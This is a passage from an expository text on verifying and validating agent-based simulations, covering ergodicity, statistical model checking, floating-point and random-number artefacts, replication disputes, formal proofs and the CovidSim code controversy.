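If two copies of the model start in different states, mutation has a chance of at least 10⁻²⁰⁵ in every generation of putting them in the same state. From then on, they can share their random draws and stay together. Because the chance never falls below this fixed positive number, the copies are certain to meet eventually, so the effect of the starting state disappears.

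Favourable initial conditions can therefore delay a collapse but cannot prevent one forever. A collapse cannot be permanent either, because the model must eventually return to every state, including those in which the norm holds. The useful long-run question is what share of the time the norm is in place. This share can't be derived from the proof, and the bound of 10⁻²⁰⁵ doesn't help judge how long the transient lasts. Galán and Izquierdo had to estimate both from their runs.

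*Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short web appendix on the same proof, notes that one sufficiently long run would also give the long-run probabilities. It counts only how many agents follow each strategy, which reduces the number of states to about 8 × 10¹⁸. It adds that the model is not ergodic without mutation, because nothing can change once all agents have the same strategy.

### Changing the parameters and the rules

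The long-run probabilities still depend on the parameters. When Galán and Izquierdo lowered the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm collapsed much sooner and was less likely to recover. Frequent mutations protect the norm because they cause occasional defections, which give vengeful agents an advantage before vengefulness has drifted far.

The payoffs for metapunishment also matter. In a single round, an agent can gain at most 3 points by defecting, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galán and Izquierdo cut the points lost by metapunishing and by being metapunished to a tenth, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly.

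Raising the reward for defection from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect. Surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs. In the equation above, this changes 4 − 169S to 11 − 169S, so agents defect when the chance of being seen is up to 6.5 per cent. Agents then see more defections and catch non-punishers more often, which keeps vengefulness high.

Galán and Izquierdo also tried three other selection rules under which successful agents tend to leave more copies. These rules fit Axelrod's verbal idea equally well, but the results varied greatly. Under one rule, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. The norm then collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability of finding it collapsed was close to 1.

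An even smaller choice also mattered. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 runs of a million generations and found that 128 (12.8 per cent) ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70 per cent for Galán and Izquierdo. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the margin of error on 128 out of 1,000 is about two percentage points.

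Mahmoud and colleagues traced it to ties. When nobody defects, every agent scores zero and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent's score equals the average plus one standard deviation. Axelrod's rule, read literally, then gives each agent two copies, and the program has to delete 20 of the 40 at random. In one case, this deletion reduced average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation, even though no agent had done better than another. Galán and Izquierdo followed the literal rule and mentioned in a note that another choice could change the long-run results. Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each tied agent once, which removes this source of drift.

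The figure of 128 may not be the long-run probability either. The proof of ergodicity applies to this version too, but slower drift could make the transient longer than a million generations. The same caution applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' results on mutation. At a rate of 0.001, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, while at 0.0001 none did. The norm must eventually collapse at the lower rate as well, so those runs may have been too short. They also did only ten runs at each of a range of rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the share of collapses peaked at 80 per cent at a rate of about 0.005. Eight collapses in ten runs are consistent with a true probability anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

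Without mutation, the final outcome depended on the initial population, and the first generation largely determined it. The theory predicts this for a model that is not ergodic. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009), generally supported Axelrod's original results.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists have automated much of this work. In ordinary model checking, a program examines all the states of a finite model to determine whether a precisely stated property holds. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that the property holds, but still has to explore the states. Statistical model checking instead estimates that probability from independent runs.

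MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that researchers have connected to many existing simulations. It treats the simulation as a black box and needs only three operations: reset the model with a given seed, advance it by one step, and read an output. The user states the property in a query language and chooses the level and maximum width of the confidence interval. By default, MultiVeStA runs the simulation 20 times, calculates the interval, and adds 20 runs at a time until the interval is narrow enough.

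Vandin and colleagues used a stopping rule that adds runs until each estimate reaches a chosen precision. They applied it to a large model of an economy, originally studied with 100 runs, to estimate unemployment and bankruptcies in each of 400 quarters. Some quarters needed up to 378 runs and others far fewer. Running simulations in parallel reduced the computing time from 15 days to about 16 hours. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) applies the same rule to another macroeconomic model.

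This rule has a weakness, because the runs that determine the estimate also determine when to stop. Suppose a model fails with probability 0.05. The probability that the first 20 runs contain no failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If none of them fails, their sample variance is zero, so under the published procedure the interval has zero width and the analysis stops with an estimate of zero. The interval is therefore wrong at least about 36 per cent of the time, even if the user asked for 95 per cent confidence.

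Budde and colleagues found that most statistical model checkers, including MultiVeStA, use stopping rules whose stated confidence holds only as the intervals shrink towards zero width. They tested a rule of the kind MultiVeStA uses on 44 benchmark problems at a nominal 95 per cent. The intervals contained the correct value 93.7 per cent of the time on average, but only 72.3 per cent in the worst case. For probabilities, they recommend using the Clopper–Pearson interval to calculate in advance how many runs are needed. This is sensible, but it cannot be done for outputs with no known upper limit, such as national income. MultiVeStA's intervals are best read as good approximations for outputs that vary moderately from run to run.

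MultiVeStA also includes a check for ergodicity. It estimates a long-run average both from one very long run and from many separate runs, discarding an estimated warm-up period each time. If the two estimates differ by more than the chosen precision, the model is probably not ergodic. If they agree, a second test checks whether the averages of the separate runs follow a normal distribution, as they should if all runs fluctuate around the same value.

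Vandin and colleagues tried this on a market in which one of two traders eventually wins all the wealth, so the price settles at either 0.2 or 0.5. They added random noise to the reported price to make the problem harder. The price averaged 0.498 in the single long run and 0.426 across the separate runs, which implies that about three-quarters of the separate runs ended near 0.5. The check correctly flagged the model as non-ergodic. An ergodic variant gave estimates of 0.4027 and 0.4035 and passed both tests.

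Passing the test does not prove that a model is ergodic. If every run is still in the same long transient, the long run and the separate runs will agree, but both will give wrong estimates of the steady state. The metanorms model might pass too early in this way, because its norm can hold for many thousands of generations before it collapses. For that model, the argument about mutation settles whether it is ergodic without any runs.

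### A language model on Schelling's board

In July 2026, Blando and colleagues used MultiVeStA to test whether their language-model agent changes the behaviour of Schelling's model. Every agent carries a sentence, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", depending on its group. The ordinary agents compare group labels directly. The one language-model agent belongs to a team that likes only blue or only red, and it counts its neighbours by calling one of two functions for each sentence.

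The first tests covered four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on this task alone. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often chose the wrong function or got stuck. The 2-billion version got stuck when it had three neighbours to classify. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions made no mistakes, but the hardest test had only six trials, three for each team. It also used only three neighbours, whereas an agent on the board can have eight. Even if the trials were independent, six correct answers out of six would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 39 per cent.

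The main experiment compared an ordinary model with a version that used a language model. It measured the share of content agents over 60 steps on a 20 × 20 board, with 95 per cent confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. In both versions, the share rose from about 0.65 to about 1, and statistical tests found no difference at any step. Each version needed 20 runs, which took about 2 seconds for the ordinary model and 8,917 seconds for the one with the language model.

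The experiment gives a good estimate of the time per call to the language model, about 7.3 seconds, but much weaker evidence that the two versions behave identically. The board has about 320 agents, so a mistake about whether the special agent is content directly changes the measured share by only 0.003, far less than the width of the intervals. The special agent's moves could also affect other agents, but the effect would have to spread widely before 20 runs could reveal it. Comparing the language model's 1,220 counts with the correct ones would have been a more sensitive test.

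### Rare events, other parameters and unlimited time

Rare events can ruin an estimate of an average even when they hardly affect the probability of a typical outcome. Suppose a model produces a loss of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise no loss. The average loss is 1, but there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 runs will all show no loss, in which case the estimate is zero with no apparent uncertainty. In an example of this kind, Budde and colleagues found that a textbook 95 per cent interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. Without a known upper limit on the loss, no statistical method can guarantee an interval for its average, because the sample may always be missing an even rarer, larger loss.

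The confidence level also applies to each estimate separately. Vandin and colleagues estimated 800 values in their economic model, each at 97.5 per cent confidence, so about 20 of the intervals would miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly. They left a correction for this to future work. For probabilities, a simple correction is to divide δ by the number of estimates. With Hoeffding's bound, 2,075 runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence that all 800 estimates are within 0.05 of the true values, compared with 738 runs for a single estimate.

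The same correction works for a finite list of parameter settings, but every setting needs its own runs. A grid of a million settings would take about 3,500 runs per setting, or 3.5 billion in total. The guarantee still would not cover settings between the grid points unless somebody proved that the probability changes slowly enough from one point to the next, and there is no obvious reason to expect that it does in the metanorms model.

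Probabilities over unlimited time are harder still to estimate, because runs of 10,000 steps can show how likely gridlock is within 10,000 steps, but not how likely it is ever to occur. Someone who knows the number of states in a finite Markov chain and its smallest transition probability can sometimes calculate how long runs must be for whatever happens afterward to have a negligible effect on the estimate. Budde and colleagues derived such a bound for the expected total of a quantity that builds up until the chain reaches a goal. For a chain with just five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05, their bound requires runs of more than 500 million steps.

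These guarantees apply only to the program that the researcher ran. The two versions of the metanorms model treat ties differently, and 1,000 runs of either give a narrow interval for that version's probability of collapse. A researcher could not tell from either interval that the treatment of ties was responsible for most of the result.

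## Errors in the program and results produced by incidental choices

A confidence interval describes the program the researchers ran, which may not be the one they meant to write. Laubenbacher and colleagues list the difficulty of validating simulation code as one of two main drawbacks of agent-based simulation, along with the shortage of rigorous tools for analysing the models' dynamics. Many authors call checking the code "verification", meaning a check of whether the program does what its specification says. They reserve "validation" for checking whether the model represents the real system accurately enough for its intended use.

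An accountant can check a payroll program for bugs by working out a few payslips by hand. Researchers don't know in advance what an agent-based simulation will do, and as Galán and colleagues point out, there would usually be little point in running it if its developers fully understood the results beforehand. An unexpected result may therefore be a discovery about the model or a mistake in the code, and researchers often can't tell which from the output alone.

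A program with a bug can also produce the expected results. Axtell and Epstein noted in 1994 that large-scale patterns in these models often survive changes in the behaviour of individual agents. If a coding error made the program skip ten of the 138 tokens on Schelling's board, the rest would probably still form segregated clusters and the output would look right. Axelrod wrote in 1997 that confirming that a model was correctly programmed was often substantially more work than programming it.

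### Errors and artefacts

Galán and colleagues divide the building of a model into four roles, although one person often fills them all. Schelling's model can illustrate each:

| Role | Task | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematician | Describes the system in ordinary language | People dislike being outnumbered by the other group | The modeller misunderstands the description |
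| Modeller | Turns the description into a formal model | Eight neighbouring squares, a threshold of one half | Another neighbourhood would give different results |
| Computer scientist | Finds a version that a computer can run | A number format and a random number generator | The chosen format or generator affects the results |
| Programmer | Writes the code | A loop over all the tokens | The loop misses some of them |

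A model contains an error if it differs from what its developer believes it to be. Galán and colleagues give the example of a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5, which is not an error if the author wanted that rule. To find errors, a reader of the code must therefore also know what the author intended, and often the author has not written this down.

An artefact is a significant result caused by an incidental assumption that the developer wrongly thought did not matter. It may occur even when the code matches its specification perfectly. For example, a modeller might divide space into square cells merely because the program needs cells of some shape, and report a result that disappears on a hexagonal grid. Once somebody discovers that the result depends on the cell shape, it is no longer an artefact by this definition and becomes a finding about square grids.

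Programmers can look for errors by rewriting the model in another language or running extreme cases, such as a world with no agents. To find artefacts, modellers have to change the incidental assumptions while keeping the important ones fixed. Mathematical analysis helps find both errors and artefacts. Norman Ehrentreich analysed part of the artificial stock market of LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer as a Markov chain and proved that its mutation rule, which should have been neutral, pushed the model in one direction. According to Galán and colleagues, some of the model's most important conclusions still held.

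### An agent that dies of a rounding error

Computers usually store fractions in a binary format called double-precision floating point, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. One half fits exactly, but one tenth does not, much as one third cannot be written exactly with a finite number of decimal places. Of the 999,999 numbers from 0.000001 to 0.999999 in steps of a millionth, only the 63 multiples of 1/64 fit exactly.

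Izquierdo and Polhill (2006), in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, give a four-line program in which this kills an agent. The agent starts with 0.6 units of energy, spends 0.2 and then 0.4, and dies if its energy is below zero. On paper it ends with exactly zero and survives. In the computer, however,

- the stored value of 0.6 is too small by about 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁷,
- the stored value of 0.4 is too large by about 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁷, and
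- the stored value of 0.2 is too large by about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁷.

All three discrepancies lower the answer, so the agent ends with −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ units of energy and dies. The result is the same for 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2. The computer has followed the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so this counts as an error only because the modeller intended ordinary arithmetic.

A discrepancy in the seventeenth decimal place would be harmless in most calculations, but here a threshold makes it cause an agent's death. That death may free a square for another agent and alter the rest of the run. Izquierdo and Polhill call such rules knife-edge thresholds.

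Izquierdo and Polhill tested Axelrod's metanorms model by dividing all the payoffs by 10. In exact arithmetic this cannot change which agents do better than others, so a run with the original payoffs and a run with the smaller ones should be identical if they use the same seed. They differed in 999 of 1,000 pairs. When Izquierdo and Polhill instead multiplied the payoffs by 10, which keeps them whole numbers, all 1,000 pairs matched. Rounding may only have had the same effect as a new seed, so the count of differing pairs doesn't show whether the norm collapses more or less often with the smaller payoffs.

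Rounding can also bias a model. Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2005), in *The Ghost in the Model (and Other Effects of Floating Point Arithmetic)*, describe a farming simulation in which two land uses should stay about equally common. Rounding errors created "ghost" land managers, and as these accumulated over 750 simulated years, one land use declined. Some random seeds produced no ghosts, so a researcher who made only a few runs might have missed the problem.

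Polhill and colleagues also reversed the order in which the artificial stock market added up its traders' orders. The order of addition does not matter in exact arithmetic, but it can in floating point. The Macaulay Institute's *Floating Point Arithmetic and Agent Based Models* gives the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, which does not equal 0.6 in floating point. The two versions gave the same output to six decimal places until step 2,007 and then diverged.

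The simplest remedy is to use whole numbers. If energy is stored in tenths, the agent has 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 and survives. Where this is impractical, a program can use interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and rounds them outwards so that the exact value always lies between them. The program can then distinguish "certainly below zero" from "possibly below zero". The agent's final energy would be a tiny interval around zero, so the program could report that the sign is uncertain, but the modeller would still have to choose what happens next.

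### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

In *Monte Carlo Simulations* (1992), Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong documented a fault in R250, a respected random number generator. R250 produces each number by comparing the binary digits of the numbers that came 103 and 250 places earlier, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match.

If the program scales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, a number's first binary digit is 1 when the number is at least one half. When both of the earlier numbers are at least one half, their first digits are the same, so the new number must be below one half. The three numbers can therefore never all be at least one half, whereas three independent draws would all be at least one half one time in eight. Checking the numbers singly or in pairs would not reveal this.

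Ferrenberg and colleagues used the random number generator R250 to simulate the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Their program repeatedly grew a random cluster of aligned magnets and flipped the whole cluster. The average energy was wrong by far more than the statistical error, and an older, simpler generator gave a more accurate value. More runs with R250 would only have narrowed the confidence interval around a wrong value.

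They could be sure of the fault because physicists had calculated the exact energy of the Ising model on a finite grid. Most agent-based models have no exact answer to compare with. Galán and colleagues therefore recommend running the same code with different generators, since a significant change in the results would reveal an artefact. If the results stay the same, the generator is less likely to have distorted them, though two generators might share a weakness.

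### Cooperation that depended on the schedule

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Defectors normally take over a population in which anybody can meet anybody. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a grid instead:

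1. Each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores b. Nobody scores anything against a defector.
2. Every player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. All players do this at the same moment.

With b = 1.85, cooperators survived indefinitely in constantly changing patterns. From most starting configurations, they made up about 32 per cent of the population.

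The scores along the border between two groups explain how both survive. A defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3b, which is 5.55 when b = 1.85. The cooperator opposite plays against six cooperators, counting itself, and scores 6, so the defectors along the border switch to cooperation. A defector at the corner of a square block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b, or 9.25. No cooperator can score more than 9, so defection spreads from the corners. Neither side wins everywhere as long as 3b is less than 6 and 5b is more than 9, so b must be between 1.8 and 2.

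Cooperators gain ground on a straight border because the whole row of defectors switches together. If only one defector in the row switches, the defectors on either side of it then have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.4, while the cooperators next to it score at most 7. The cell that switched will go back to defecting on its next turn if nothing else nearby has changed by then.

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected in 1993 that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everybody act at once. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. Updating all players simultaneously reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns. When they instead updated at most one player at a time, using current scores, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any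 start with at least one defector. When players acted on out-of-date scores, some cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more of it.

Nowak and colleagues replied that cooperation could survive without simultaneous updating. According to Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Huberman and Glance had tested only one combination of payoffs. Nowak and colleagues tested several, with and without simultaneous updating, and included copying rules that involve chance. They found cooperation under many of these conditions, but their evidence consisted of pictures of the grid, which make it hard to measure the effect of the updating schedule.

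Grilo and Correia measured this on an 80 × 80 grid without self-play. At each step, each player updated with probability α, so all players updated together when α = 1 and few did when α was small. An updating player adopted cooperation with a probability equal to the cooperators' share of the total score around it, with each score first raised to the power m. Players nearly always copied the highest scorer when m was large, but often copied a less successful player when m = 1.

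Lowering α generally reduced cooperation when m was large, as Huberman and Glance would expect, but increased it when m was small. Testing only the two extremes of α can also mislead. With m = 8 and b = 1.35, the share of cooperators at α = 0.1 was within about two percentage points of its value at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 it was 23 points lower.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, returned to b = 1.85 and changed one assumption at a time. Updating players in a random order eliminated cooperation, and so did removing self-play, apart from small clusters that sometimes survived if almost everybody cooperated at the start. Setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma, had the same effect as removing self-play. When players chose at random 4 per cent of the time, the share of cooperators dropped from about 32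 to 15 per cent, and when they did so 5 per cent of the time, it dropped to 3 per cent. But with b = 1.3, more than half the players cooperated in the long run even with all four changes in place.

If Nowak and May regarded simultaneous updating as incidental, the persistence of cooperation at b = 1.85 was therefore an artefact. Their broader idea, that cooperators can survive by living next to one another, holds up much better when the reward for defecting is smaller.

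When the same game is run without self-play, the long-run share of cooperators at b = 1.4 differs sharply from the shares at 1.3999 and 1.4001. The difference is real, though it could be mistaken for a rounding error because adding 1.4 five times in floating point does not give exactly 7. In exact arithmetic, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 7, the same as a cooperator with seven, and this tie occurs only at b = 1.4. *Robustness and fragility* suggests checking with whole-number payoffs. Payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation and 7 for defecting against a cooperator give the same game without rounding, and the difference remains.

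### Writing the program again

Modellers can vary only the assumptions they have noticed. A second programmer who works from the published description may expose others by filling its gaps differently. Axtell, Axelrod, Epstein and Cohen helped to establish this kind of comparison in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), which compared Axelrod's model of how culture spreads with Sugarscape. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, describe the three levels of agreement that the 1996 study distinguished:

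- Numerical identity means that the two programs produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence means that their results are statistically similar enough over many runs.
- Relational alignment means that the results change in the same way, so that if raising an input raises an output in one program, it also does so in the other.

Numerical identity is rarely practical, because it requires the same random draws in the same order and the same rounding.

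In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) reimplemented a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod of how cooperation might evolve among strangers. Each of its 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that other agents can see. In each generation, every agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Each donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent is then compared with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score has an offspring. Tags and tolerances occasionally mutate.

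With three or more meetings per generation, the new program's donation rates were within 0.2 percentage points of the published ones. With two meetings, however, agents donated 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent in the original. Edmonds and Hales's second, independently written version also gave 42.6 per cent.

The original article did not explain what happened when two agents had equal scores. The new programs chose between them at random. When Edmonds and Hales always kept the current agent instead, the rate dropped to 4.4 per cent, which closely matched the published figure. When they always kept the other agent, it rose to 49.6 per cent. A likely reason is that replacing agents in ties lets some agents leave extra copies by luck, which creates groups with identical tags.

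They also changed "no greater than" to "less than" in the donation rule, and donations stopped at every setting. The original rule makes even an agent with zero tolerance donate to anyone with an identical tag. Under the new rule, agents with zero tolerance donate to nobody, and they take over the population. Adding slight noise to the tags when agents reproduced, so that offspring were no longer exact copies, cut the donation rate with three meetings from 73.7 to 4.0 per cent.

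Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to sufficiently similar agents can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales narrowed this claim to compulsory donations to agents with identical tags, in groups that can copy themselves exactly. All three programs had produced closely matching results at most settings, but they shared the rule that made the original explanation look right. Comparing programs that all contain the same assumption cannot show whether that assumption causes the result.

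Wilensky and Rand had more trouble getting their program to match the original, a model of ethnocentrism by Axelrod and Ross Hammond. Agents of four colours live on a 50 × 50 grid. Each agent has one rule for agents of its own colour and another for agents of other colours, and ethnocentric agents help only their own colour. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three.

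Wilensky wrote the first version during a talk by Axelrod, and it seemed to confirm the results. A closer comparison, with ten runs of each program, found significant differences. The averages, in per cent, changed as follows during the search for the causes:

| Measure | Original | First replication | Measures corrected | Final replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
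| Cooperative actions | 74.2 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 74.7 |

Rand first suspected the way neighbours interacted, which was simultaneous in one program and one-sided in the other. He and Wilensky then proved that this made no difference. Each interaction only adds to or subtracts from an agent's chance of reproducing, so the totals at the end of the round are the same.

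The next problem was that a graduate student had mistaken a variable called "cc-count", the number of agents who help everybody, for the number of cooperative encounters. Correcting this made the programs agree slightly less well. Wilensky and Rand then noticed that their agents reproduced before interacting rather than afterwards, so newcomers had no chance to raise their chance of reproducing first. This led to fewer births and a smaller population, whose results varied more from run to run. Finally, Hammond noticed that the new program, unlike the original, did not shuffle the list of agents before they reproduced, so those early in the list always got first choice of the empty squares.

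After these changes, two of the three measures no longer differed significantly from the original. Cooperation still did, but Wilensky and Rand accepted the replication because the main claim was about ethnocentrism. That is reasonable for the general claim, but with only ten runs, the final comparison would usually have missed a true difference of two percentage points in the share of ethnocentric agents. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence when researchers have kept changing one program until the differences disappeared.

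Two teams can also make the same mistake if they misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way or use the same faulty library. Wilensky and Rand advise replicators not to study the original code too early, since they may unconsciously copy its author's choices. Even two error-free programs with identical output provide evidence only about the settings tested.

### Proving that the code is correct

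A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can establish that code meets its specification for all possible inputs. Edmonds and Hales wrote in 2003 that such proofs had been done only for extremely simple programs and were impossible for simulations like theirs, but that judgement is now out of date.

In *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) modelled a market in which software agents buy and sell through a trusted mediator. They wrote it in Soda, a language that translates into Scala to run the program and into Lean to prove things about it. They proved that changing an entry in a list leaves the list's length the same, so updating an item cannot create or destroy one. They acknowledge that this property looks simplistic, and it would still hold if every sale transferred the wrong amount of money.

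The two translations also handle numbers differently. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but the Scala version uses machine integers, in which adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number. So a theorem such as "n + 1 is greater than n" is true in Lean but not always in the program that runs. The proofs also do not cover the Java libraries that the program uses.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, an operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code that can run on several processors at once. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 1.6-million-line proof, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned it and designed the main abstractions. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one in the formal model of the processor, and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

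Their main theorem covers every order of events on the processors. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of the permitted error messages. Many agent-based simulations are shorter than xv6, so similar proofs should be feasible for them, although someone would have to specify the arithmetic and the random number generator precisely. Attempting such a proof would have revealed the rounding error that killed the agent, provided the specification used ordinary arithmetic.

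Somebody still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. The xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run it to see that it does. At one point they also had a theorem about recovery from crashes that the proof assistant had accepted because its proof was correct. The theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An AI agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but nobody noticed until Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked whether the project was finished.

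A specification for an agent-based simulation normally consists of the local rules, the schedule and the starting conditions. Proving that the code meets this specification shows that the program computes each configuration correctly from the previous one, but not where thousands of steps will lead. For example, two versions of Nowak and May's model with b = 1.85 could both be verified, one updating all players at once and the other updating them one at a time. Both proofs would be correct, yet cooperation would persist in one program and disappear from the other. Verified programs for the five-voter election could also produce a win for either candidate, depending on the specified schedule.

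A specification can also include a claim about entire runs, as the xv6 specification does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that claim using invariants, statements that are true at the start and remain true after every step. They could look for suitable invariants because people had designed the kernel to behave in a known way, whereas nobody designed Langton's ant to build highways. Verifying that a program turns the ant and recolours the cells correctly would be easy, but if the specification also included "the ant always reaches a highway", verifying the program would require proving the highway conjecture.

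## Whether a correctly running model describes the world

A program can meet its specification exactly even if the specification is wrong about the world, so a model needs validation as well as verification. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, follow the simulation researcher Robert Sargent in judging a model's accuracy by its purpose and the situations it is meant for. A traffic simulation might be accurate enough to estimate the average delay on a bridge but not to predict which drivers will be late.

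Suppose somebody proves that a program for the agent-based SIR epidemic matches its specification, then applies it to cholera, which people catch mainly from contaminated water. In the simulation, keeping people apart would end the outbreak, but people in the real town would still catch cholera from the well they share. Checking the code would not reveal the mistake, which is the assumption that infection passes directly from person to person.

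Proving a theorem about a model, like simulating it, does not show that the model describes the world. For example, in the four-agent system whose first agent adds up all four states modulo 2, every run can be proved to reach a fixed point within two steps, but nobody has suggested that any real system behaves this way.

### One pattern, many models

Adiga and colleagues write that researchers modeling large social and technical systems usually compare a model's output with past records, such as the number of infections during a flu season. They warn that a good fit can mislead because several models may fit the same records.

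Suppose that 80 per cent of a town caught a disease. The SIR equations give this result with R0 = 2. They also give it with R0 = 3 if 12 per cent of the town was immune from the start, since the final-size equation then becomes

z = 0.88 × (1 − exp(−3z))

and its solution is again about 0.80. The two models disagree about what would happen in a similar town that had vaccinated a random half of its people beforehand. In the first model, the reproduction number falls to 1 and there is no major outbreak. In the second it falls only to 3 × 0.88 × 0.5 = 1.32, and about 19 per cent of the town still catches the disease.

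The early growth rate of cases may also distinguish the models. If infections last a week on average, cases at first double every 4.9 days in the first model and every 3.0 days in the second. Records showing a doubling time of about five days would therefore count against the second model, unless its infections were also made to last longer. If they last 11.5 days on average, its cases also double every 4.9 days at first, and the final size of its outbreak stays the same. Telling the models apart would then require finding out how long patients really stay infectious, or testing stored blood samples for immunity from before the outbreak.

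Matching several patterns is stronger evidence than matching one, but only if the modeller could not have adjusted a parameter to fit each new pattern. Larooij and Törnberg recall John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five.

Models with quite different rules can also produce the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg report the complaint that Schelling's model makes segregation look like a natural result of people's preferences and leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in certain districts. One could write another simulation in which nobody minds who their neighbours are, but lenders refuse loans to stars outside one part of the board. It could also end with neighbourhoods that are 90 per cent one kind. A map of the finished city would not show which model was right, though records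 of loan applications might. This matters to a government because banning the lenders' policy would change the outcome in only one of the models.

### Harder tests

Researchers can make a comparison more demanding by fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. A model whose parameters fit only chance patterns in the first part will usually do badly on the second.

A study by Adiga and colleagues illustrates the difference. Online players, each connected to a few others, had five minutes to form words from their own letters and letters they requested from their neighbours. The researchers built two models of a player from the recorded actions, then simulated the games with each. One model came closer to the real results on all five measures, including the number of words formed and the number of replies received. Since both models came from the same set of experiments,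 the comparison shows which one describes those games better, but it is weaker evidence about games on a different network.

Adiga and colleagues point out that a simple statistical model may predict flu cases accurately without explaining why one season was milder than another. A model that predicted last year's epidemic may also fail once a new policy or a frightening news report makes people more careful. And planners often want to know the effects of something that has never been tried, so there are no past records of it.

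In sensitivity analysis, researchers vary the inputs over plausible ranges and measure how much the output changes. If a conclusion holds throughout, it does not depend on having guessed the inputs exactly. But *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, which deals with an epidemic model of individual people, separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the structure of the model. Changing the inputs cannot add a route of transmission that the program leaves out, so the paper recommends comparing the output with independent observations or with other models.

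### The CovidSim dispute

CovidSim is an agent-based epidemic model that researchers at Imperial College London adapted from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. It distributes simulated people, who can infect one another in households, schools, universities and workplaces, according to real population density. On 16 March 2020 the team, led by Neil Ferguson, published the model's predictions in a paper known as Report 9. According to the University of Cambridge, the model's results suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing, and commentators have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed.

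The team did not release the code immediately, and many outsiders were unimpressed when they could read it. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reported that software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". One critic who found it horrible added that such faults are to be expected, because scientists who write programs usually aren't software specialists.

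Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, then reran the simulation independently. CODECHECK (2020), a project he had co-founded to check the programs behind scientific papers, published his certificate on 29 May. Eglen used a reworked version of the code, and his results were identical to those Ferguson had obtained with it. Most of the results differed from the original figures in Report 9 by less than 5 per cent, and the trends were the same. Eglen did not review the epidemiology.

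*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) also set out to replicate the information the government had in March. Another team reproduced Report 9 exactly with the original code, but only in a particular cloud-computing environment. The same code gave different results on a Linux machine, and the team didn't investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version.

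These reruns show that the program produced the predictions in Report 9, but not that the program was free of bugs or that the predictions were accurate.

### How far the predictions spread

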